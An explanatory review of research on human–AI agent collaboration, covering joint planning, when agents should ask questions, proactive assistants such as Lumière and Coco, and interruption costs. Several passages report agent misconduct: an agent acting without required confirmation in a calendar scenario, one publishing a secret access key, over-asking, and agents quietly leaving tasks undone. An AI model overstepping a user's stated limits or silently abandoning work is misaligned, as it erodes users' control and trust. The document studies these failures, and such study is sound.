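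In *CowPilot*, people mainly rescued a stuck agent, and agents get stuck less often now than in early 2025. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied work where the user also knows things that the agent cannot find out. In 150 sessions, 99 people planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the related-work section of a research paper. Person and agent shared a workspace and could act or send messages without taking turns. Participants preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions.

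These participants were judging work they had helped to make, and the autonomous agent had only their opening request. Some of the advantage therefore comes from extra information, though the purpose of working together is to get that information from the user. Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as agents that gave no progress reports or ignored messages. Satisfaction was lowest for the writing task, at 3.06 out of 5, because people with firm views on how to organise the literature had to instruct the agent step by step.

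Tests with language models playing the user showed another drawback of involving the user. With a limit of 30 steps, a travel-planning agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a plan in 99% of cases when it worked alone and 68% when it worked with a simulated user. Adding a stage in which the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait raised the second figure to 94%. Real users always got a result, because they kept pressing the agent until it delivered one.

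Mozannar and colleagues also used simulated users, testing Magentic-UI on 162 difficult research questions. It answered 30.3% of them correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agent produced none, which happened in 18% of tasks, so an unknown part of the gain comes from the simulated user answering in the agent's place.

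### Why a shared plan did not produce well-placed trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on an agent's plan helps people judge it. The study had 248 paid online participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulation. Participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions as it worked. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it. They counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one.

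| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Average score after users could edit it | Participants whose trust was well placed, across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Setting an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Booking flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
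| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

On average, people's trust was well placed about half the time in all four groups, so letting them edit the plan made no difference. The rows of the table suggest that this was because people trusted nearly every plan they saw, and three of the six plans were good.

Editing also damaged correct plans. The agent set the alarm correctly in 89–95% of cases when users left the plan alone and in 75–82% when they could edit it. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step although it could carry out only one action per step. That task always failed without edits and succeeded only 10–13% of the time with them. Taking part in the planning raised participants' mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

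This is good evidence against treating an accepted plan as a checked plan. It is weaker evidence about whether joint planning is worthwhile, because every task had one correct answer written by somebody else. Participants had no preferences of their own to add, whereas users of Magentic-UI and Cocoa edited plans mostly to add preferences. The agent's rigid plan format also gave participants many ways to break a working plan.

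Later work with a stronger agent found the same weakness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used Magentic-UI, whose plans users can edit, to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In follow-up studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps can hide a bad assumption. One aquarium user found that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

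### When joint planning pays

Joint planning is most likely to help when the user has preferences they haven't written down, when several routes would work but the user would accept only some of them, and when the run is long enough for a wrong start to waste significant time. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop charger. Searching a large online shop is a good plan unless the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger.

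Joint planning is seldom worthwhile for short tasks. In three of the four sets of web and research tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, and a plan that short adds little to the user's original request. Joint planning also takes more effort than it saves when the draft is already right or the user cannot tell whether it is.

The formula for checking an agent's work also applies to its plans. Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to process a claim, one plan in ten would waste the whole run, and reading a plan takes two minutes. An employee who notices half the bad plans saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 minutes per claim and breaks even. An employee who notices only one in five, which is closer to what participants managed in the plan-then-execute study, saves 48 seconds, less than the time spent reading. Better models make reading plans even less worthwhile,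 but the agent still needs to learn what the user wants.

For recurring work, Magentic-UI can turn a finished run into a saved plan that the user can edit and reuse. The employee can plan the October claim carefully, then check only what is different in November. Showing the agent's assumptions beside the steps also helps, because "October means the date of purchase" is easier to dispute than "collect October's receipts". However, when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of requirements and assumptions for finished work, people found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

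### When a question is worth its cost

However carefully two parties plan, the agent will run into things that the plan left open. It then has to guess or ask. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the cost of undoing it, exceeds the cost of the question:

*p* × *r* > *q*

If a question takes the user one minute to answer and a wrong guess leads to 30 minutes of rework, the agent should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above one in thirty, or about 3.3%. It should therefore ask at a 10% chance, where the expected loss from guessing is 3 minutes, but carry on at 2%, where the loss is 36 seconds. Unlike the earlier formula for checking an agent's work, this calculation has no term for the user's chance of catching an error, because it assumes that the user knows the answer. If the user would have to guess too, asking achieves nothing.

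A wrong guess takes longer to undo as more work comes to depend on it. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the October claim covers purchases made in October or charges that reached the card in October. Correcting a wrong guess takes almost no time before the agent has entered anything, but might take half an hour after forty entries. The agent should therefore raise foreseeable doubts during planning, or at least before the first step that depends on the answer.

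Asking questions in batches can also save the employee time. A doubt that carries a 2% chance of 30 minutes' rework has an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, which doesn't justify a one-minute interruption. Three such doubts add up to 1.8 minutes, and the employee might answer all three in a minute and a half. Two of the twelve people in the Magentic-UI study asked for questions in batches. The agent should put the questions in a list, because agents often run several into one sentence, and people answer the first and miss the rest.

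Besides taking time to answer, a question can disrupt the user, delay the agent while it waits, and, if the agent asks too much, reduce the user's confidence in it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) take all three effects into account in *LHAW*, a set of tests from the company Scale AI. If the employee is in a two-hour meeting, an agent that stops work until it gets a reply may lose two hours over a question that takes a minute to answer, so it should carry on with whatever does not depend on the answer.

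An agent can also state an assumption and continue, instead of asking or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests research agents on incomplete requests and sorts their responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption takes the user a few seconds and works well for a spreadsheet category. It doesn't help once a message has gone to a hotel, so the rule that the agent checks with the user before doing anything irreversible still applies.

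### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The formula assumes that the agent knows it is guessing. To test this, Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could usually make good progress on and removed a piece of information from each, such as the goal, a limit, the location of a file or some background. They ran the tasks several times to see whether the gap mattered, which left 285 incomplete versions. The agents could question a simulated user who knew what was missing.

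Results for three of the models on 100 of these tasks, which involve calling other software, show how differently they behaved:

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. All three models solved at least 93% of the complete versions, so asking questions recovered only part of the success lost when details were missing. GPT-5.2 asked too often. It asked in 97% of all runs, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the runs on the 20 tasks, out of 100, where agents could reliably work out the missing detail. Opus 4.5 gained about as much with far fewer questions. The Gemini models tended to ask too little, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of programming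 tasks.

Vague wording misled agents more than missing information did. An agent might notice that the instructions omitted a file and ask about it, but if they mentioned "the file" without identifying it, the agent often confidently picked one. An employee who writes "use the usual category" may therefore get a worse result than one who leaves the category out.

All these models are about a year old, and newer ones may have better judgement, but tests from this autumn suggest that the problem persists. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to agents' questions would raise success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear. When the instructions leave out a constraint, the estimated gain in completed work is only 1.2 points, and compliance with the constraint improves by 4.5 points. This is a problem for office work, where the missing information is often a rule, such as a limit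 on hotel rates, and the agent can finish the job without learning of it.

Training can help an agent decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to weigh the value of a question. In one test set, it asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. That was the best result among the methods compared, but the agent still chose wrongly on about one instruction in six. The 84% figure is more useful because an agent can score perfectly on the first measure by questioning every instruction. HiL-Bench, a benchmark that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes, likewise penalises both needless questions and failures to consult a person.

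How often an agent asks may depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. In *AM-Bench*, request rates varied about twice as much between the programs surrounding the model as between models. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions for running computer systems, found that a small OpenAI coding model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex software as in a rival program. The paper conjectures that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. In the same tests, agents that stopped almost never refused outright. They either asked a question or left the task undone without asking, which a user could easily mistake for caution.

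Designers can also tell the agent how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the busy user, questions fell from 266 to 124 over 300 runs, and the gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points of partial credit. The busy user avoided more than half the questions and kept about two-thirds of the benefit. Such a setting is easy to build, and the right value for the same employee differs between a quiet morning and a day of meetings.

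### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and both sets address scope and pausing. For autonomous work, the September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the user and model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, what data and systems it may use, and when it must pause. This scope can be set in conversation with the user or built into the product. The model may not widen it without the user's confirmation, and every scope needs an end, such as a time limit or a check-in at which the user must agree to continue.

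Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do as one standard of a conscientious professional, but it doesn't require an agreed list of limits before work starts.

The two documents are closer on side effects. The Model Spec tells the model to keep side effects small, favour reversible steps and tell the user about effects that matter. If it is unclear whether the user would approve and the model cannot ask, it should find a safer way to do the task or stop and explain. The constitution asks for special caution over destructive actions and says that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. It also says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways around this, such as asking a question while it continues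 with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

For the expense claim, OpenAI's approach would have the employee or the product state at the outset that the agent may draft messages but not send them. Anthropic's would rely more on the model's judgement to stop before sending them. An explicit scope is easier to check afterwards, but nobody can list every side effect in advance. For example, the agent in *OSWorld 2.0* that published a secret access key was carrying out a request to publish. The model's judgement can cover unlisted cases if it notices them, but the tests of incomplete instructions show that models often don't. A designer can combine the two approaches by listing the few actions that always need a pause and leaving smaller doubts to the model.

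## Deciding when the agent should offer help unasked

An agent that watches the screen can also start work that nobody has given it. When an employee opens a hotel receipt on the last day of October, for example, the agent might offer to begin the expense claim, or begin it without asking. The employee may welcome the help, or may only be looking up the hotel's phone number. The agent has to infer which, and the designer has to decide how confident it must be before it makes a proactive suggestion, which is an offer of help that the user did not ask for and may decline.

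### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft researchers began working on this problem in 1993 in a project called Lumière. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a study in which people did spreadsheet tasks in Excel while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could infer users' goals but were usually unsure of them, and some goals became clear only after a period of confusion. Poor advice misled users, who took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. This convinced the expert that the guess had been right and led to more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts gave less advice and worded it conditionally ("if you are trying to do this, then...").

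The Lumière prototype replaced the expert with a Bayesian network, a model that infers things a program cannot observe, such as whether the user wants help, from things it can. Its evidence included searching through several menus, pausing after steady activity, undoing a recent action and using a long series of commands where a shortcut existed. Each clue is weak alone, since a pause may only mean that the phone rang. The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem, kept a lasting record of the user's skills, and continuously updated the probability that the user would welcome help. When that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust, a small window offered help.

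The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97 in January 1997, was a reduced version of Lumière. It covered many more goals, up to thousands in each application, but it considered only a few recent actions, kept no lasting user profile and did not estimate the user's competence. It also left out the part that decided when to offer help. Users saw Lumière's inferences only when they asked for help, so the animated paperclip's unprompted tips were not based on any estimate that the user wanted them.

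The Assistant became notorious for unwelcome help, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. People complained that it interrupted them when they knew what they were doing and that it repeated offers they had already declined. The omissions probably contributed to both problems, because an assistant without a user profile has little basis for distinguishing experts from beginners or for making fewer offers to someone who always declines them. The product's failure is therefore weak evidence against Lumière's threshold, which Microsoft never shipped.

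### A threshold for speaking up

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for software in which either the user or the machine may start a step. In deciding whether to step in, the machine should treat the user's goal as uncertain, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, take into account what the user is attending to, and ask about uncertainties that matter. To limit the harm from a wrong guess, it should do less when the user's goal is unclear, and users should be able to start, stop and correct the service easily. The remaining principles call for automation that is worth more than doing the job by hand, polite behavior, a memory of recent exchanges and continued learning.

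Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not identify a date and time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month.

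The choice between these options depends on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal. Suppose the outcomes have the following values, which are invented for illustration:

| Option | User has the goal | User does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.6*p* |
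| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |

Asking is worth less than acting when the user does want the help, because it takes a moment to answer. It is worth more when the user doesn't, because declining an offer is easier than undoing an action. The agent should start asking at the point where asking and doing nothing are worth the same:

1.0 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, so *p* = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

It should stop asking and act where those two options are equal:

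0.7 + 0.1*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

If the agent puts the chance that the employee wants to start the claim at 0.3, it stays silent, since doing nothing is worth 0.82 and asking is worth 0.73. At 0.6 it asks, which is worth 0.76, compared with 0.68 for acting. At 0.9 it starts the claim. An agent that could not ask would start the claim above a probability of 0.57 and do nothing below it. Being able to ask therefore lets the agent speak up at a lower probability, but it also raises the probability the agent needs before acting on its own.

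The bounds move with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Changed values | Silent below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | None | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| A wrong action costs more | Acting without the goal falls to 0 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| A wrong action costs far more | Acting without the goal falls to −1 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| The user is in a hurry, so missing help hurts more | Doing nothing with the goal falls to 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
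| The user is concentrating on something else | Without the goal, asking falls to 0.5 and acting to 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

If a wrong action would do more harm, only the upper bound rises, because that harm does not affect the choice between asking and staying silent. As the harm grows, the upper bound approaches 1 and the agent has to ask before nearly every action. The fixed rule of checking first applies to steps the user cannot undo, whatever the value of *p*.

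Few users could rate how bad an unwanted offer is on a scale from 0 to 1, so LookOut let them set the two thresholds directly instead of specifying the utilities. An agent today could do the same with one slider for how readily it offers help and another for how readily it acts.

Few products seem to weigh offers in this way. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, restate Horvitz's rule as expected benefit minus the disruption of interrupting, with silence as one of the options to compare. They reviewed public material on five coding agents, most of which could start work on a schedule or after an event such as a code change. None documented calculating the disruption or deliberately choosing to stay silent. Companies may do more than they publish, but running an agent on a schedule does not establish that anyone wants to hear the result.

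### Scoring an agent's offers

To see whether an agent's guesses are any good, someone has to compare its offers with what the user wanted. Suppose an agent considers whether to speak at 100 moments in the employee's week, with these results:

| | Employee wanted help | Employee did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent offered help | 15 | 10 |
| Agent stayed silent | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of offers that the employee wanted, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of needs that the agent noticed, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of moments without a need when the agent offered help, which is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.67 here, and it falls sharply if either precision or recall is low.

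Overall accuracy can make a useless agent look good, because an agent that never spoke would be right at 80 of the 100 moments. F1 has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the 70 correct silences. Some papers use "false alarm" for the share of *offers* that nobody wanted. By that definition, the agent in this example has a false-alarm rate of 40% instead of 12.5%.

### Guessing the user's goal from the screen

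Lumière's builders had to define its clues by hand and collect them with a special version of Excel. Current models can read almost any screen. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded people's keyboard and mouse use, clipboard contents and browsing while they wrote, programmed or went about daily life. Software merged these records into longer segments, and a language model described them in ordinary sentences. The agent read the descriptions and either proposed a task or stayed silent.

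Three people judged each proposal in a sample and could also mark that no help was needed. Lu and colleagues used these judgements to train a second model to stand in for the user and score agents on 233 real events. Their best agent, a small open model with extra training, had 100% recall but only 50% precision. OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well, with 98% and 48%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini sometimes offered help when the user had merely switched programs. Telling the models to offer only essential help did not solve this problem. The models are now old, but they made the same mistake that made the Office Assistant unpopular, which was offering help when it wasn't needed.

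Letting GPT-4o make up to three suggestions at once reduced the share of unwanted offers from 52% to 36%. This drop overstates the benefit to the user, because an offer counted as accepted if any of the three suggestions was good, and the user still had to read the others.

An agent of this kind either speaks or doesn't, so its estimate of *p* and its threshold are both hidden inside the model. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes the uncertainty visible. It turns screenshots and other records into plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. After seeing a wedding invitation, for example, it might record that the user has been invited to a wedding with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit with a confidence of 0.4. It also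 estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date, since "is a PhD student" stays true much longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

Eighteen people checked statements that the system had drawn from their own email. They rated 76% of the statements accurate overall, and all of those to which the system had given the highest confidence. Confidence scores that reliable could be used in a threshold rule, but they measure whether a statement about someone is true, which is slightly different from whether that person wants help. Someone may need a suit and still not want an agent to look for one. Gumbo, an assistant built on the same system, also has to judge whether an offer would be welcome before making it. It found one of the researchers a place to rent a suit within budget. Five people used Gumbo for five days, and two of them asked to keep it, which is encouraging, but five people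 are too few to show how often such offers would be welcome.

### Coco: learning when one person wants help

Using one threshold for all users when deciding whether to offer help ignores how much people differ. *Who's Asking For Help?* (Hui and Boutilier, 2006) identifies uncertainty about each person's needs and preferences as a central difficulty in tailoring software. An agent could learn those needs and preferences from how each user responds to its offers.

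Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, do this with Coco, a desktop assistant from a group based mainly at NVIDIA and Stanford. (Shao also led the earlier Collaborative Gym study.) It works in a loop:

1. A small model, the observer, reads recent screenshots together with notes from earlier activity. It writes down what the user is doing, what the user probably wants, and whether to offer help.
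2. If the answer is yes, Coco shows a brief offer, and a separate agent prepares the help.
3. Coco treats an accepted offer as a correct decision and a rejected or ignored one as a mistake.
4. It also looks back through the record for needs it missed, such as repeated operations, signs of being stuck, or the user turning to an AI tool without prompting.
5. It uses these corrections to update the observer, either by rewriting a list of rules in its instructions or by training a small set of additional weights.

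The fourth step matters because an agent that learned only from rejected offers could avoid all criticism by never speaking.

To test the observer without recording real people, Shao and colleagues took 108 recorded work sessions from OSWorld 2.0 and invented four users with different preferences. They used a large language model, Kimi-K2.6, to label whether a given user would want help at each moment. They kept a label only if two further runs produced the same one, and people reviewed the moments labelled as needing help. The benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, has 3,279 labelled moments. Coco learned from the earlier moments and was tested on the later ones.

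Before adaptation, the observers rarely offered help. One observer, Qwen-3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, detected 17% of the needs. After Coco rewrote its instructions, it detected 49%. Its precision rose from 42% to 48% and its average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.7% to 24.9%. The best adapted versions of two other models reached F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.35, up from 0.18 and 0.12.

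Shao and colleagues describe the adapted observers' false-alarm rates as slightly higher, but this model's rate rose more than fivefold, from 4.7% to 24.9%. If an agent decided once a minute whether to offer help, and the user needed none in 400 minutes of a working day, the lower rate would produce about 19 unwanted offers and the higher rate about 100. A real product could limit how often it offers help, but it would then miss more occasions when the user needs it.

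The average also combines very different results for the four invented users. The last column below shows the score an agent would get by offering help at every moment, calculated from the benchmark's label counts.

| Invented user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands repetitive work to agents | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Delegates whole tasks eagerly | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
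| Wants to learn, with help only when stuck | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the two users who often wanted help. An agent that always offered help would score almost as well on average, though its false-alarm rate would be 100%. Coco was more selective, and its decisions were right 78% of the time, up from 65%. But an agent that always offered help to the eager delegator and never to the other three users would be right 81% of the time. Coco seems to have learned more about which users want a lot of help than about when to offer it.

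The same model then ran on 10 people's computers for a week of ordinary work. Because the users' screens stayed private, the researchers collected only three kinds of event. A thumbs-up on a suggestion counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened suggestion as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. The F1 score from these events rose from 0.20 on the first day to 0.52 by the end of the week. The score was zero for six of the ten users on the first day, but all six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

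The rules Coco learned also became more specific. On one researcher's computer, it first learned that a visible "TODO" was a good reason to offer help. By the fifth day, it offered help only while the user was filling in the "TODO", not while they were reading through the document. By the seventh, it had learned that this user welcomed help with writing new material but preferred to insert checked material themselves.

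### How far to trust Coco's results

The invented users are the weakest part of the benchmark. A model decided what they wanted from a short description and the visible screen, while a real person's wishes also depend on mood, deadlines and what happened in the last meeting. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the method in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, which re-ran ten published studies of assistants with simulated people and reproduced their main conclusions. However, reproducing a general finding, such as that people prefer gentle interruptions, is easier than predicting whether one person wants help at a given moment.

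Simulated judges may also miss the kind of mistake that people mind most. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), language models rated how much users would trust various agents. The ratings largely followed the quality of the agents' work and were affected only slightly by whether an agent had gone further than its user wanted, but the 30 people in a companion study cared a great deal about this.

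The week-long test with real users is better evidence, but it has no comparison group. Participants may have learned what Coco was good for while it was learning about them, and ten people are too few to separate the two effects. An unopened suggestion is also hard to interpret, because the user might have been away from the desk.

Missed needs are a bigger problem. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that people may want help without asking for it, and the study could count only the needs they voiced. If a user accepts ten offers, rejects five, and asks for help five times while Coco is silent, the F1 score is 0.67. If the user would have welcomed help on another 15 occasions but never asked, the true score is 0.44. The score would also rise if people stopped asking Coco for help, even if its offers were no better. The improvement over the week is probably real, but 0.52 likely overstates how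 well Coco detected what people needed.

### The case for and against agents that speak first

The main argument for proactive agents is that people often don't know when to ask for help. A user has to recognise that an agent can do the task, remember that the agent is there and describe the job. Someone who has always matched receipts by hand may never think of delegating the task. In the Coco study, one participant was learning new material when Coco suggested making quiz questions, an idea she then used repeatedly. Her case also shows that an unrequested offer can help someone do the work themselves instead of taking it over.

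The study's measure depends on people asking for help when they need it, so it cannot show how large this benefit is. If users don't know when to ask, nobody would report the absence of the most valuable offers.

The most serious objection is that the agent has to watch all the time. Its screenshots can contain bank balances, medical appointments and private messages from people who never agreed to any recording. Designers usually reply that everything can be processed on the user's own device. Coco's observer can do this, with an average response time of 2.8 seconds on a computer with a powerful consumer graphics card. During the week-long study, the screen recordings stayed on the participants' machines. However, the agent that prepares the help currently benefits from larger models in the cloud, so notes about the user may leave the device. Shaikh and colleagues also describe a design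 for General User Models in which all data stays on the device, but they ran the language model on secure servers.

Even fully local processing would keep the record only from the company that made the agent, not from an employer who manages the laptop, a family member who knows the password or a thief. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance, and call for consent that users can withdraw. Collecting less is a stronger protection. Shaikh and colleagues' system includes a filter that tries to remove anything the user would not expect it to record. LookOut needed only the open email to offer its one service, and an expense agent could likewise watch only the company portal and a receipts folder.

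Loss of control is another objection. In one scenario that Oh and colleagues gave their 30 participants, a user tells an agent to get confirmation before adding study sessions to a calendar, but the agent later adds one without asking. The session is suitable and conflicts with nothing, yet in cases like this participants' trust fell by an average of 1.9 points on a five-point scale. When the agent went back to respecting the user's wishes, trust recovered by only 1.3 points. Participants were responding to written scenarios rather than using their own calendars, but Horvitz's calculation should still count some loss of future trust as a harm of acting without permission, even when the agent has guessed the goal correctly.

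Several Coco users wanted to see more of what it had learned about them and to have more control over it. Coco can show the preferences it has learned and let users edit or reject them, but the researchers turned off editing during the study to measure automatic learning, a reason that doesn't apply to a product.

Finally, users may not want much of the help. The agent could instead prepare help quietly and show it later, so a wrong guess would inconvenience them little. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues accepted only 27% of correct help that competed with their current work, but 98% of help prepared while they were away, even when it needed corrections. Silent preparation still uses computing power and requires access to the user's files, so it addresses the complaint about interruptions but not the one about observation.

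### Setting the bar

On this evidence, unrequested offers are easier to justify than unrequested actions. Lu and colleagues' best agent was right about half the time when it offered help, and so was Coco in the benchmark. With the illustrative utilities above, a probability of 0.5 is high enough to justify asking but not acting. But an average precision of 50% may combine some very good offers with many that should never have appeared, so a designer should check precision separately for each kind of offer.

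For the expense claim, a sensible starting point is an agent that watches only the portal and the receipts folder, offers to collect receipts near the end of the month, and starts nothing until the employee accepts. If the employee accepts every month, they can let the agent collect receipts without asking, since this step only reads files, but the permission should not extend to other steps.

The threshold for offering help is too low if the user dismisses most offers, closes them unread or turns the feature off. It is too high if the user often asks for something soon after the agent decided not to offer it, or keeps doing a job by hand that they gladly delegate once someone points out that the agent can do it. This last sign won't appear in a log of accepted and rejected offers, so the designer has to find it by occasionally asking users or watching them work.

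## Timing a suggestion and counting the cost of interruption

A useful offer can still do harm if it arrives while the user is busy with something else. Suppose the agent finds October's last hotel receipt while the employee is writing a difficult paragraph of a report. Its offer to start the expense claim would be just as useful twenty minutes later, when the paragraph is finished. The interruption cost is the lost time, errors and annoyance caused by drawing a person away from a task. Horvitz's rule for when to speak up requires an estimate of this cost, and the available measurements are easy to misread.

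### The stages of an interruption

An interruption has five stages:

1. **Notice.** The user sees or hears the signal. Even a user who ignores an offer has spent a moment on it.
2. **Switch.** The user leaves the current work, perhaps after finishing a sentence.
3. **Handle.** The user reads the offer and accepts, declines or answers it.
4. **Return.** The user goes back to the earlier work, often after looking at other things on the way.
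5. **Recover.** The user works out where they were and picks up the thread.

An agent's log usually covers only the handling, because the other stages happen in the user's head or in other windows. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) captured more of the sequence by installing logging software on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, collecting 2,267 hours of activity. The software recorded which windows were open, which one was in use, and when an email or instant message set off an alert. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed the alert was the reason.

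| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Alerts that people responded to within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before going back to any earlier window | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Average further time before resuming the earlier work, after a quick response | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

People often spent those nine minutes on a whole session of email, not just the message that triggered the alert. Once in the email program, they opened messages about seven times as often as before the alert, and they wrote and sent more too. In interviews, people said they felt in control of when they switched but seemed largely unaware of how long they stayed away.

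People also took significantly longer to return to a window when less than a quarter of it was visible than when more than three-quarters was. An agent that opens a large panel over the user's report therefore hides the best reminder to go back to it, while a small tag at the edge of the screen leaves the report in view.

These times describe what happened after an alert, which is different from how much time people lost because of it. Everyone the researchers interviewed said they checked email regularly without prompting, and answering email is part of the job. The times also varied widely, with an average of 9 minutes 33 seconds and a standard deviation of more than 13 minutes.

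### Speed, stress and losing one's place

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, compared interrupted and uninterrupted work in a laboratory. They asked 48 people, most of them German students, to play a human resources manager answering 12 emails. Each person did this three times, once undisturbed and twice while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes. In one interrupted round the supervisor asked about human resources, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

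| | Undisturbed | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding the questions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors in the emails | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale up to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, people working on emails went faster when someone repeatedly interrupted them with questions, and they made no more errors. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers suggest that people speed up to make up for time they expect to lose. Their speed was the same whether or not the questions were on the same subject as the emails, so an agent cannot assume that a relevant remark is harmless.

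The task times in this result exclude the minutes spent on the questions, so the questions didn't help anyone finish the whole session sooner. The errors were mostly misspellings and typing mistakes, so a hasty decision would not have counted as one. A later paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reports longer task times and no effect on stress, the opposite of this result on both points. The safest reading is that interruptions do different kinds of harm in different tasks, and that finishing on time doesn't prove they were harmless.

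Very short interruptions can cause a particular kind of error. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order. The letters of UNRAVEL helped the students remember the order. Each step required a simple choice, such as whether a character was red or yellow. About every six steps, the screen changed and the student had to type a few characters before continuing.

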